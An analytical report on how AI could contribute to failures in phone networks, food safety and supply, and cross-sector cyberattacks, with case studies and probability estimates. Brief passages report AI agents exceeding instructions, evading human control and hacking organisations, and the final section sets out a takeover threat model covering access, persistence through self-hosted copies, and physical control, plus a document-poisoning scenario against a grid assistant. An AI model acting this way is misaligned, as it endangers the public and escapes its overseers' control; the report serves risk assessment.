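The category covers less than its name suggests. The European Commission gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The Act's explanatory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 55*), so Cloudflare's bot filter would probably fall outside the category. Kiro probably would too, because it is a general programming tool.

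It is less clear whether the category would cover the imaginary system that closes gateways at night. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, AI can be a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health, even if nobody designed it for safety, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. A failure that blocks emergency calls should meet that test. But the explanatory text describes safety components as parts that the infrastructure doesn't need to function, and a phone network needs something to direct its calls. The final guidelines should settle this, preferably by naming emergency calls.

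Aviation, shipping and food supply are not in this category. Aircraft have their own EU safety law, so EASA is writing separate rules for AI. A cold store's temperature controller isn't in the category, although AI that protects the store's electricity supply could be.

### How plausible is the scenario?

AI already has substantial authority over networks where operators let it adjust radio equipment, and coding agents can get more whenever an engineer gives them broad permissions. A bad change can spread in seconds or minutes, while people in these cases needed between three and 14 hours to undo the damage. Backups are often less independent than they look, since a spare gateway may run the same software and a phone may never connect to a rival network. The safe state to return to is usually the last settings that worked. Shutting the network down is worse, although it may help phones find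 another operator. The same fault can affect the whole network at once unless the operator divides the network into regions that update at different times.

Ordinary failures will keep blocking emergency calls. An Australian Senate inquiry examined eight failures between 2018 and July 2026, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in Australia during 2027 is about 60%. The Nationals, citing Telstra's evidence to the Senate, reported that an outage at the company in mid-2026 caused errors on 604 emergency calls. The cause may have been a 20-year-old time server worth about $30,000, according to Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026).

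Leaving attacks aside, there is perhaps a one in 50 chance that AI changing settings on a live network blocks hundreds of emergency calls somewhere in the world in 2027. The chance that an operator or investigator publicly blames AI in any role for such an outage is higher, perhaps one in ten, mostly because engineers increasingly use AI to write code and plan changes. People could die in either case, as they did in Australia, though probably only a few. The chance that an AI mistake cuts off a whole country's phones and internet for several days is much lower, probably below one in 1,000, because most countries have several operators with different equipment, and engineers usually restore a failed network within about a day.

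## Food: could AI cause mass poisoning or shortages?

People usually have more time to correct a mistake in the food supply than in a phone network. If a supermarket's software orders too little milk, somebody can order more the next day. Contamination is harder to correct because people who eat contaminated ham may not fall ill for weeks, and thousands of others may have eaten it by then.

AI could do serious harm in three main ways. Unsafe food could get past an AI inspection or a process that AI controls. Ordering and delivery software could fail and leave shelves empty. Many farms could follow the same wrong advice and lose their harvests at the same time.

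### How much authority AI has over food

Food factories use machine learning mostly with cameras and X-ray machines, to find stones, bones, glass and damaged produce. These machines often reject food without a person's approval, but they detect visible defects, and food that carries Listeria or Salmonella usually looks normal. If a sorting machine missed a tenth of the stones, some people would break their teeth, but the failure wouldn't cause an epidemic.

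AI also influences where inspectors look. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most American food apart from meat and poultry, has tested machine learning for choosing which shipments of imported seafood to examine. In 2021 it said the method could almost triple the chance of picking a dangerous shipment. In 2025 it gave its staff a language model called Elsa and said they were using it to identify inspection targets, among other things. People still carry out the inspections. A model trained on past violations could keep sending inspectors to the kinds of factory that failed before and miss a new problem elsewhere. Choosing some inspections at random would help reveal problems the model misses.

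Supermarket staff can change the orders that forecasting software prepares, but they can't check thousands of items, so the software has more control in practice than it does formally. On farms, AI mostly gives advice, although some sprayers use cameras to select which plants to treat.

### How a dairy stops underheated milk

Food companies control contamination with a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A critical control point is a step where the company can remove a hazard or reduce it to a safe level. The international guidance is Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969), whose 2022 revision added tools for finding these points. APCER, a certification company, lists the seven principles of HACCP, which look like this for pasteurised milk:

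| Principle | In a dairy |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Raw milk can carry Salmonella, Listeria and dangerous E. coli |
| Find the critical control points | Heating kills these bacteria |
| Set limits | At least 72°C for at least 15 seconds |
| Monitor | Instruments measure the milk's temperature after the 15 seconds |
| Correct | A valve sends underheated milk back |
| Keep records | A recorder stores the temperatures |
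| Verify | Somebody tests the instruments and the valve |

The State of Alabama's *Alabama Administrative Code* describes the equipment. A pump pushes hot milk through a holding tube, and the pump's speed and the tube's dimensions ensure that the milk spends at least 15 seconds inside. The milk then passes a thermometer and a separate recorder that controls a valve. The valve lets the milk continue if it has reached 72°C and otherwise sends it back to the tank at the start. If the valve loses power, it automatically returns to the position that sends milk back.

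Suppose the dairy lets an AI system control the heating, and the system saves energy by letting the milk cool to 70°C. The valve sends the milk round again, so the dairy loses production but nobody gets sick. People could be poisoned only if the AI also controlled the valve, or if a faulty sensor registered cool milk as hot. Testing the equipment therefore matters, and in Alabama it is done by a health officer or, in dairies on the HACCP list, by qualified staff.

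The valve is a good safeguard against a bad AI decision because it is fast and doesn't depend on the software that made the decision. But it can't stop contamination that happens later. In 1985, pasteurised milk from a dairy near Chicago caused more than 16,000 confirmed Salmonella infections. Investigators suspected that raw milk had leaked into the pasteurised milk through a connection between the pipes.

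### Safeguards that work slowly

Batch testing should detect some of what gets past the valve, but it can easily miss contamination that affects only a few packs. If 1% of the packs in a batch are contaminated and a laboratory tests 60 packs from the batch, it has about a 55% chance of finding no contamination (0.99⁶⁰). It would have to test about 300 packs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one contaminated pack. Testing more packs costs money and destroys food, so factories rely mainly on controlling the process.

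If the tests miss the problem, the next safeguard is a recall. Companies keep records of who supplied each batch and who bought it, so they can trace contaminated food and remove it from sale. But somebody has to discover the outbreak first. People have to fall ill, see a doctor and give samples, and a laboratory has to match the bacteria from different patients. Investigators then ask the patients what they ate several weeks earlier.

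The Boar's Head outbreak of 2024 shows how long it can take to recall contaminated food. Listeria in the company's sliced meat, mainly liverwurst from a factory in Jarratt, Virginia, made 61 people ill and killed ten of them, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The first known patient fell ill in late May, but the recall began only on 26 July. It eventually covered more than 7 million pounds of meat.

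The outbreak had an ordinary cause, poor sanitation at the factory. Inspectors had repeatedly recorded mould, insects and dripping condensation there, so better detection might not have prevented the outbreak. An AI tool that flagged the factory would have helped only if somebody had then stopped production and fixed the problems.

Fewer inspections would barely affect the dairy's valve from day to day, but faults would have more time to do harm. If a sensor can fail at any time, a fault lasts an average of three months before the next test when an inspector tests the sensor every six months, and a year when the tests are two years apart.

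US food safety oversight had weakened in several places by 2025. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in January 2025 that the FDA had not met its food inspection targets since 2018. In April, after staff cuts, the FDA suspended a programme that checks whether laboratories test milk accurately, although the laboratories kept testing milk. In July the CDC cut from eight to two the number of germs that one of its surveillance networks had to track. Listeria was among those dropped, though the CDC still tracks it in other ways. The FDA also delayed from January 2026 to July 2028 a rule requiring better tracing records for higher-risk foods.

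An agency that uses AI to make up for missing inspectors still needs inspection results to train the model and to check whether it is right. With fewer inspections, a bad model would be harder to detect.

### The refrigerator attacks of October and November 2026

Cooling is another critical control point for many foods. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers in hundreds of shops across France and turned up the temperature. Some units were at 50°C for about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Staff threw out meat, melted ice cream and other spoiled food.

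A joint report by French intelligence and cybersecurity agencies gives the most widely used count, about 700 sites. The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026) says most were supermarkets, but some were small butchers or food factories, and one was a slaughterhouse. France has about 10,000 supermarkets, so the attack hit at most 7% of them. Chandrashekar gives a lower count of more than 500 stores in the Indian Express. Shops in Belgium and the Netherlands also had trouble that month.

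Intermarché, a French supermarket chain, estimated the losses at tens of millions of euros in one day, although accounts differ on whether this figure covers only its own shops or the whole country. There were also at least 15 fires, according to the French report, and these could easily have killed someone. The attackers had also disabled automated alerts, according to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026).

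A similar attack followed on the night of 1–2 November. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* counted at least eight affected countries: Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reported at least nine, and Yeni Safak's *Cyberattacks on European refrigeration systems threaten food security* at least ten. The highest count, at least 11, comes from the news site The Record, as cited in Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). The counts probably differ largely because reports from Germany, Greece and Italy came in later.

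The November attacks hit more countries but fewer shops. Reuters counted more than 100 affected establishments. Carrefour said the attack had hit 15 of its 700 Belgian stores, according to The Korea Times' *New cyberattack on supermarket fridges sweeps across Europe* (2026), and one Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 worth of meat. Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack on supermarket fridges across 6 European countries, freezers reach 50°C* reports that in one Stockholm store the heating began at about 2 a.m., and all the freezers had reached 50°C by the time staff noticed at 5:30 a.m.

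Some of the more alarming temperatures reported are settings that the equipment may never have reached. Hackers set a refrigerator at an Athens butcher's shop to 150°C. Yeni Safak reports that this destroyed the stock, but the owner told Greek television that the meat was unaffected, according to an Associated Press article in The Korea Times, *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*.

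The most dangerous target on the same night was cold storage for the French blood service, not food. Attackers tried to heat the stores from -30°C to over 110°C. ITPro's *French blood service hit by cyber attack* (2026) reports that an on-call technician noticed the temperature rising, and staff stopped the attack before it damaged anything.

On 9 November France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran* reported that Iran denied involvement and that nobody had officially attributed the November attacks. The French agencies cited the attackers' digital infrastructure, similarities to earlier attacks and traces of Farsi. The infrastructure is better evidence than the Farsi, since an attacker could plant a few words to mislead investigators.

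### Whether AI helped the attackers

People had good reason to suspect AI, because AI systems had recently hacked into organisations while evading human control. Belgium's cybersecurity centre also expressed a general worry about hackers using AI, but offered no evidence about the refrigerators.

Investigators and security experts blamed poorly secured equipment rather than AI. Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said this "wasn't an AI attack". Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the controllers, said most of the affected systems were old products that no longer got security updates. Richard Horne, who heads the centre, said the French ones were "connected directly to the internet with default passwords".

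Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace agreed that there was no evidence of AI and said the techniques did not require it. Her view is somewhat more credible because Darktrace sells AI security products and could benefit from public alarm about AI attacks. She and Chichester spoke only a day after the November attacks, but both were right to focus on the equipment. The hackers may have used AI for a routine task such as writing a script, which would be hard to detect afterwards. The chance that they needed AI to carry out the attacks is probably below one in 50.

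The weakness extended beyond the shops they hit. The security company Forescout found nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries. By 5 November the number of exposed controllers of the affected makes had fallen by 53%, according to Infosecurity Magazine. British shops mostly use another make, in which researchers found a serious flaw in late October. Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers* reports that British teams took thousands of those controllers offline, some by hand, though smaller companies may still be exposed.

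### Why a freezer should refuse to heat to 50°C

After the November attacks, Patrick Lamplmair of the security company Tributech proposed that equipment check every setting against physical limits before applying it. His example became the headline of ITPro's article *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*. Such a check is a good principle because it would block an unsafe setting whether it came from a hacker, a technician who typed the wrong number or an AI system used to save electricity.

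A limit on the temperature setting isn't enough, however. Freezers have to warm their cooling coils briefly to melt the ice on them, and in some Belgian shops the attackers switched on this defrost function. The equipment therefore also needs a limit on how long defrosting can last and a cut-out that stops the heating when the air gets too warm.

These limits should also be out of the attacker's reach. If they are settings in the controller, anyone who takes over the controller can change them. A simple thermostat with no network connection would be safer, though it might need a switch that staff can use on site when they clean the freezer. Fitting such protection takes time. The company that runs refrigeration for Delhaize in Belgium had been trying to protect its customers since October, but the units needed physical modifications, and the November attack came before the work was finished.

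Shops also need an independent temperature log. Food Processing's *Feds Warn U.S. Grocers About Refrigeration Cyberattacks in Europe* quotes a 5 November bulletin in which US agencies warned that attackers could hide the real temperature from staff, and that people could then eat unsafely stored food. Meat that gets warm overnight and cools again may look normal in the morning. A battery-powered thermometer with its own memory and alarm would show that the meat had warmed. An alarm that runs on the refrigerator's controller may fail when the controller does, as the alerts in France apparently did.

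Nobody is known to have been poisoned because of these attacks, and the EU's food commissioner said food security was not at risk. The attacks caused costly disruption, but most shops could still sell food, and those that had lost their stock could order more.

### When the distributor stops

A cyberattack on a food distributor can leave shelves empty without spoiling any food. On 5 June 2025, United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main supplier of the US supermarket chain Whole Foods, discovered intruders in its systems and took some systems offline. It supplied more than 30,000 locations from 55 distribution centres and warehouses, according to The Record's *United Natural Foods says week-long cyber incident will impact quarterly income* (2025).

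A photograph in *Cyberattack on Whole Foods supplier that left store shelves bare* (Grantham-Philips, 2025) shows that shelves at a Whole Foods in New York were empty by 10 June. According to company statements collected in UNFI (2025), most distribution centres were shipping again by 13 June, but UNFI was still restoring electronic ordering two days later. On 26 June, three weeks after the attack was discovered, UNFI said its core systems were back and deliveries were closer to normal.

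Some shops tracked deliveries with pen and paper in the meantime, which kept food moving but couldn't replace software that handles about 250,000 products. Nothing UNFI or The Record reported suggests that AI was involved.

The effects can be worse where people have few other shops. Ade Clewlow of the security company NCC Group said "people were literally going without the basics" in remote areas after attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op in 2025. UNN's *Hackers attacked hundreds of supermarkets in Europe* reported that an October 2026 attack on the warehouses of the Dutch chain Albert Heijn also left some shelves empty.

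A bad AI forecast would usually do less damage than these attacks. If the software ordered 20% too little bread, staff would see the gap the next day and could raise the order. A shortage would last only if the error continued and people couldn't correct it, perhaps because nobody remembered how to order by hand. Shops should therefore practise ordering by hand.

Stocks and other suppliers give shops time to adjust, but those suppliers rarely have much spare capacity. Suppose a shop gets half its fresh food from one distributor, and its other suppliers can deliver 20% more than usual. If the distributor stops, the shop gets 60% of its usual fresh food (0.5 × 1.2). It will have gaps on its shelves, but people nearby can still eat. Fresh food runs out first because nobody can store much of it, while tins and dried food may last for weeks.

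Several supermarket chains can also depend on the same software. Blue Yonder, whose supply-chain products include machine-learning forecasts, suffered a ransomware attack in November 2024. The British chain Morrisons had to use a backup process and said the attack was disrupting the flow of goods to its shops. The attackers caused this disruption by making the software unavailable, without needing to corrupt a forecast.

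### The same wrong advice on many farms

Tzachor and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities*, warned about using AI across large areas of farmland without studying the side effects. A system that aims only for the highest yield might recommend too much fertiliser or pesticide. Harvests could be excellent at first while soil eroded, fertiliser polluted rivers and pesticide killed useful insects. Tzachor and colleagues recommended involving ecologists in the design and trying such systems under close supervision before using them widely.

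The side effects are hard to notice because the advice seems to work. A farmer measures the harvest every year but may not measure the insects. When one farm uses too much pesticide, insects from neighbouring farms can help replace those it kills, but if every farm in a valley follows the same advice, there may be no healthy population left nearby.

Agriculture had a shared failure of this kind long before AI. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop, because most of the country's maize had an inherited trait that made it vulnerable. Seed companies had bred in the trait to make hybrid seed cheaper to produce. Each farmer's choice of seed was reasonable, but together those choices left much of the national crop with the same weakness. The loss was expensive but didn't cause a famine, and growers switched to other seed for the next season.

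Later work has supported part of the 2022 argument. In *Large language models and agricultural extension services* (2023), Tzachor and other colleagues tested GPT models on technical advice for Nigerian cassava farmers. They found shortcomings and recommended keeping human experts involved. Their findings are evidence that the advice can be wrong, but they don't show that many farms would follow it or lose a harvest.

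AI weather forecasts already reach farmers on a large scale. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. The forecasts did well and predicted a pause in the monsoon's advance. If they had been badly wrong, many farmers might have planted at the wrong time in the same few weeks. But farmers might still be worse off without the forecasts, since their own guesses can be wrong too. Sensible precautions are to publish the uncertainty with each forecast and to compare several models, preferably ones with different weaknesses.

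No harvest failure is publicly known to have resulted from AI advice. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a poor harvest has many possible causes and few people would think to check what a chatbot had recommended.

### How plausible are the three scenarios?

| Question | Unsafe food | Empty shelves | Wrong farm advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authority does the AI have? | It rejects visibly bad food and helps choose what inspectors examine | It prepares many orders, which staff can change | Mostly advice, though some sprayers act alone |
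| How long is there to intervene? | Seconds at a dairy valve, hours in a cold store, days or weeks after sale | Usually days | Weeks to a whole season |
| Is the backup independent? | A dairy valve mostly is; a refrigerator's alarm may not be | Other suppliers are, unless they use the same software | Local experts and other crops can be |
| Is there a safe state? | Stop production and hold the batch | Order by hand and use stocks | Go back to methods that worked, if planting isn't over |
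| Can the fault strike everywhere at once? | Yes, through shared controllers | Yes, across a chain or one software company's customers | Yes, across a region |

The chance that an AI mistake in a food factory causes an outbreak that kills ten or more people in 2027 is probably below one in 1,000, because simple equipment and ordinary hygiene still control the most dangerous steps. AI is more likely to contribute by directing inspectors away from a dirty factory. The chance that this happens before an outbreak of that size in 2027 is perhaps one in 200, but investigators might never discover it.

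Cyberattacks will almost certainly empty some shelves again in 2027, whether or not the attackers use AI. There is perhaps a one in 50 chance that an AI ordering mistake leaves a large supermarket chain short of basic foods for several days. The chance of such a mistake causing a national food shortage is probably below one in 1,000, because people could buy from other chains and staff could take over the orders.

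Wrong AI advice is also unlikely to cut a large country's harvest by 10% in 2027. The chance is probably below one in 1,000, because farmers plant different crops in different conditions and many don't use AI for their main decisions. The risk will rise if most farmers come to rely on the same few models to choose seed, fertiliser and planting dates.

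## Cyberattacks, hurried repairs and shared software: failures that reach several sectors

Engineers design most safeguards for faults that happen by chance. They assume that a fault in a machine won't switch off its alarm, and that two separate computers will rarely fail at the same time. Trouble from outside the sector can make both assumptions wrong. Attackers may disable the alarm first, as they did in the French refrigerator attacks. A company rushing to fix a security flaw may install the same bad patch on its main system and its backup. An airline, a port and a supermarket may all depend on software from one supplier, so a single fault could affect all three.

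AI can make any of these more likely, even where nobody has given it authority over aircraft, ships, phone networks or food.

### Attacks that AI carries out alone

On 16 November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out the entire break-in without human involvement. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but did not name a group or a government.

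When Google warned earlier that hackers were using AI agents, it said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack (eSecurity Planet, *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*).

People still built the system and connected it to AI models, and one of its files contained instructions for a human user. The case is therefore evidence that hackers can automate their work, not that an AI decided to attack anyone. Google sells security services and may benefit from public alarm, but it has the attackers' code and server, which is far better evidence than most claims about AI attacks have.

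Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI did not necessarily find all of the extra ones.

Otto reports that the automated tools work fast but leave obvious traces. This may not matter to someone who breaks into a thousand websites and expects to lose access to most of them, but it is mildly reassuring for power stations and ports, where an attacker may need to stay hidden for months while learning how the equipment works.

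### From an office computer to a rudder or a valve

Websites don't move anything. To do physical damage, an attacker has to reach operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

An AI that broke into a shipping company's email would still need a connection to a ship's steering computers to turn the ship, and there may not be one. It would also have to give a command that the ship's equipment accepts, which varies from ship to ship. The crew could respond by steering from the compartment that houses the steering gear. For the attack to cause an accident, the ship would also have to be somewhere that a wrong turn is dangerous. Similarly, an attacker who turned down the heating in a dairy would still have to defeat the valve that sends underheated milk back.

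Human attackers have overcome obstacles like these. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. In 2017, hackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which were designed to shut the plant down before an accident. The hackers apparently made a mistake, and the controllers shut the plant down safely. If the hackers had been more careful, they might have removed the protection without anyone noticing.

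Those attacks took skilled teams a long time. AI could reduce the skill and time required, but there is no publicly known attack in which AI moved industrial equipment without a person directing it.

An attack can also stop a physical service without reaching the equipment that runs it. In May 2021, criminals locked some of the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations in several states ran out of fuel. The attack on the food distributor UNFI emptied shelves in a similar way. Keeping control computers separate from office computers therefore protects people better from poisoned milk than from shortages.

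There is about an even chance that a cyberattack carried out mostly by AI will disrupt flights, shipping, phones or food deliveries somewhere for a day or longer in 2027. The chance that such an attack kills ten or more people is much lower, perhaps one in 100, because the attacker would usually have to get past both the limits built into the equipment and the people who run it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

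The threat of a cyberattack can lead organisations to shut down their own services. On 21 October 2026, the PHP Foundation announced two critical flaws in the web programming language PHP that could let a stranger take control of a server. The foundation gave 18 hours' notice so that defenders could prepare to install the patch. In the meantime, governments advised affected organisations to take their systems offline, and several European government websites became unavailable, Hindustan Times reports.

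The advice turned out to be reasonable, because details of the flaws leaked within hours, more than 12 hours before the patch was released. The patch also did not cover older versions of PHP, according to Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi. Volunteers did much of the repair work.

Sundararajan credits the discovery to the AI firm Calif, which used OpenAI's models, and Google's security company Wiz, which used in-house models. Hindustan Times credits two members of a consortium led by OpenAI. The accounts differ on the groups' affiliations, but both say that AI found the flaws. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible but couldn't produce a working one. This suggests that AI did something people had not managed, though few people may have been trying.

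How much damage attackers did is less clear. The chief executive of Cloudflare, Matthew Prince, said attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions. Attempts often fail, however. Google saw hundreds of supposed attack programs within days, most of which didn't work. The day after the announcement, the security firm Hunt.io told Reuters that the criminals it tracked did not seem to have a working tool yet. Prince had heard of some successful break-ins, but he called the evidence anecdotal.

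Taking a website offline is fairly safe, since people just have to wait to download a form or pay a fine. Shutting down air traffic control or emergency call systems is more harmful. If researchers announced an equally bad flaw in software that those systems need, the operators could keep running the flawed software, install a barely tested patch, or stop the service. Each choice could do harm, and they might have less than a day to decide.

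### Whether rushed patches caused the November outages

On 18 November, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a report from The Washington Sun. According to the newspaper, Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that hurried repairs of flaws found by AI caused that week's outages. Its sources were three unnamed people familiar with the private talks.

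Other evidence supports part of this. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the team of Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked the NSA outage and the banking outages to botched patches. This may not be independent confirmation, since Warner's staff could have heard about the same talks. In *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, Betz (2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed AI-related security patching for recent banking glitches. Moynihan is a better witness because he gave his name and should know what happened at his own bank. But his explanation is also flattering, since a bank that broke something while protecting its customers looks better than one that was careless. Bank of America was, however, patching on a large scale. It had hired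 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forlini.

There is perhaps an 80% chance that a patch for a flaw found by AI caused at least one of the bank outages. JPMorgan Chase attributed its outage to a software bug, which could have come from a bad patch, but the bank didn't mention a patch.

The theory does not explain all of the week's outages. The ground stop began with an upgrade from copper to fibre, and Microsoft has not said what its July fix was for. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, call the outages the "first true wave of unintended consequences" of powerful AI, yet the first cause they list is the FAA's old wiring. NPR's McLaughlin (2026), in *AI models are propelling rapid growth and revealing vulnerabilities*, is more accurate in attributing most of the outages to planned updates.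 But she then describes these updates as security patches, and the FAA's was not one.

The large number of patches makes failures like these more likely. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one serious break would be about 16% with 170 fixes and about 75% with 1,400. The real figures should be lower because few customers need every fix, but hurried testing raises them.

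Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is annoying but better than letting it collapse. The comparison is fair when attackers can use the flaw, but an outage may do more harm than a flaw that nobody is likely to exploit.

### The argument over "Software Beirut"

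The journalist Josh Tyrangiel came up with the name "Software Beirut" for a time when essential services work on most days but fail so often that people have to plan around the failures. Libnanews' *Software Beirut* explains that when public electricity fails in Lebanon, some households have a generator or pay a private supplier, and the rest go without. Tyrangiel thinks software security is becoming similar, because a bank can afford a large security team and a local hospital can't. He first used the phrase on 13 November, before he knew why flights had stopped.

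Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity writer, made the phrase famous a few days later. In a thread that Menon reposted, she called it an "incredibly apt analogy" and predicted a period of cascading failures. She argued that AI was finding serious flaws about three times as fast as a year earlier and that attackers could exploit them before a fix existed, so software makers were rushing out patches that broke things. Meanwhile, she said, companies were adding AI tools to old systems that few people understood well enough to repair. She added that nothing she had heard contradicted the official view that bad updates caused most of the outages.

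Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, checked Perlroth's figures. The number of published flaws had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025, but the public data he examined do not show whether the number of serious ones tripled. The number that defenders should patch urgently had barely increased. Perlroth put the average time before attackers exploit a flaw at minus seven days. The security firm VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation was 120 days for 2025 and 80 days for January to June 2026. Both could be right, because a few flaws that attackers exploited long before publication can pull the average below zero and leave the median at several months.

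Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file transfer tool curl, disagrees that all these flaws will lead to a wave of attacks. He told Reuters that AI tends to find exotic bugs that are hard for attackers to use. His opinion is worth taking seriously because curl runs on an enormous number of devices and he has to deal with such bugs himself. The overall figures also support him. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws published in 2026, or about 1.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age*. That share may rise as attackers get to the newer flaws. The PHP flaws are a counterexample, since Hindustan Times describes the attack on them as simple.

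Stenberg's point counters Perlroth's argument about attacks but strengthens the one about repairs. If most AI-found bugs are hard to exploit, companies are taking down their own systems to fix many problems that would never have hurt them. They could patch the few flaws that are exposed to the internet and easy to exploit within hours, and test the remaining patches for the normal period. Choosing which flaws to patch first is difficult, because an attacker with AI may find an easy way to exploit a bug that looked obscure.

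It is unclear how long this will last. Prince expects "a couple years" in which every week feels like a disaster, followed by safer software once companies have repaired the old flaws. Steinhauer also expects a peak and then a decline. A decline is plausible for old programs with a limited number of bugs, but less likely for new code, which programmers are now producing much faster.

### Common causes and cascades

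On 3 December 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, published *Load-Bearing*, a paper about relying on AI in critical infrastructure. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to electricity, transport and communications faster than people are learning to manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still haven't solved. They want operators to make AI systems more resilient now, before it becomes too expensive to change course.

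Most AI in aviation, shipping and food only gives advice, so "essential" overstates its present role. But the warning about timing is a good one, because the FAA, for example, will find it much harder to return to its old traffic flow system after switching it off.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that the dependence is mutual, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a phone company uses AI in a distant data centre to diagnose network faults. If a network failure cuts off the data centre, the engineers lose their diagnostic tool when they need it to find the fault.

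A failure can reach several sectors in two ways, which look the same to the public but need different remedies. In a cascade, a failure in one service brings down others that depend on it. That happened in the November ground stop, when a communications network failed and flights stopped even though the airlines' aircraft and crews were ready. In a common-cause failure, the same fault brings down several services separately. If a phone company and the FAA's contractor had each installed a device with the same bad setting, for example, phones and flights could have stopped together that afternoon without either failure causing the other.

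An independent satellite link would help air traffic controllers in the cascade, because they could bypass the broken network. It wouldn't help with the common cause if its ground station contained the same device. The FAA would then need different equipment, or a rule against changing every site at once.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK* that otherwise separate organisations can share a weakness if they rely on the same AI models, data or software suppliers. In their invented example, an attacker alters a document that an electricity company's AI assistant relies on. The assistant recommends an unsafe change that looks normal, and a tired operator accepts it. Other software then reuses the wrong information, which strains neighbouring systems and slows the recovery. Thapa and colleagues call the scenario realistic. It is reasonable to test for, but each step would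 still have to get past the grid's protective equipment.

### Whether an AI could seize infrastructure by itself

In the most frightening scenario, an AI takes over power, ports and phone networks on its own initiative and keeps people from taking them back. This goes further than the attacks AI executives warn about, and it would require at least three things.

- **Access.** It would have to get into the computers that run equipment, at many organisations with different systems.
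- **Persistence.** It would have to keep running while defenders changed passwords, wiped machines and cut connections. It would also need a steady supply of computing power, which somebody could notice or switch off.
- **Physical control.** It would have to make the equipment obey it and stop staff from pulling the plug or taking over by hand.

AI agents have occasionally exceeded their instructions and broken into other organisations' computers, so there is some precedent for an AI acting without orders, but much less for the rest of the scenario.

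| Step | Have people done it? | Has AI done it without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Break into ordinary computers | Yes, constantly | Yes, according to Google |
| Break into control systems | Yes, in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia, for example | No publicly known case |
| Stay for months while defenders try to remove them | Yes, some skilled groups | No publicly known case |
| Use that access to do physical damage | Yes, including the refrigerator attacks | No publicly known case |
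| Hold several sectors against their operators | No | No |

Persistence may be easier than it sounds. A company can cut off a rogue agent that uses its model over the internet, but it can't cut off models that people host themselves, which the attackers in Google's report also used. An AI with copies on thousands of machines would be hard to remove completely.

Keeping control of physical equipment looks much harder, because power stations and ports need people to repair them, and those people can disconnect a computer. But an AI could stop a service without keeping control of the equipment. If operators couldn't trust their control systems, they might shut down the service themselves, as Colonial Pipeline did.

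The chance that an AI acting on its own takes control of infrastructure in several sectors in 2027 and keeps it for a week is probably below one in 1,000. This estimate is less reliable than most single-sector estimates, because AI's hacking ability is improving quickly and there are no earlier cases to learn from.

### Why widespread failure is not yet permanent catastrophe

An attack that stopped flights, phones and food deliveries across a continent would not necessarily end civilisation. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to that outcome into five steps: a dangerous process causes real-world damage, the damage spreads, attempts to stop it fail, the result becomes a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole, and people fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Evidence for one of these steps does not prove the next.

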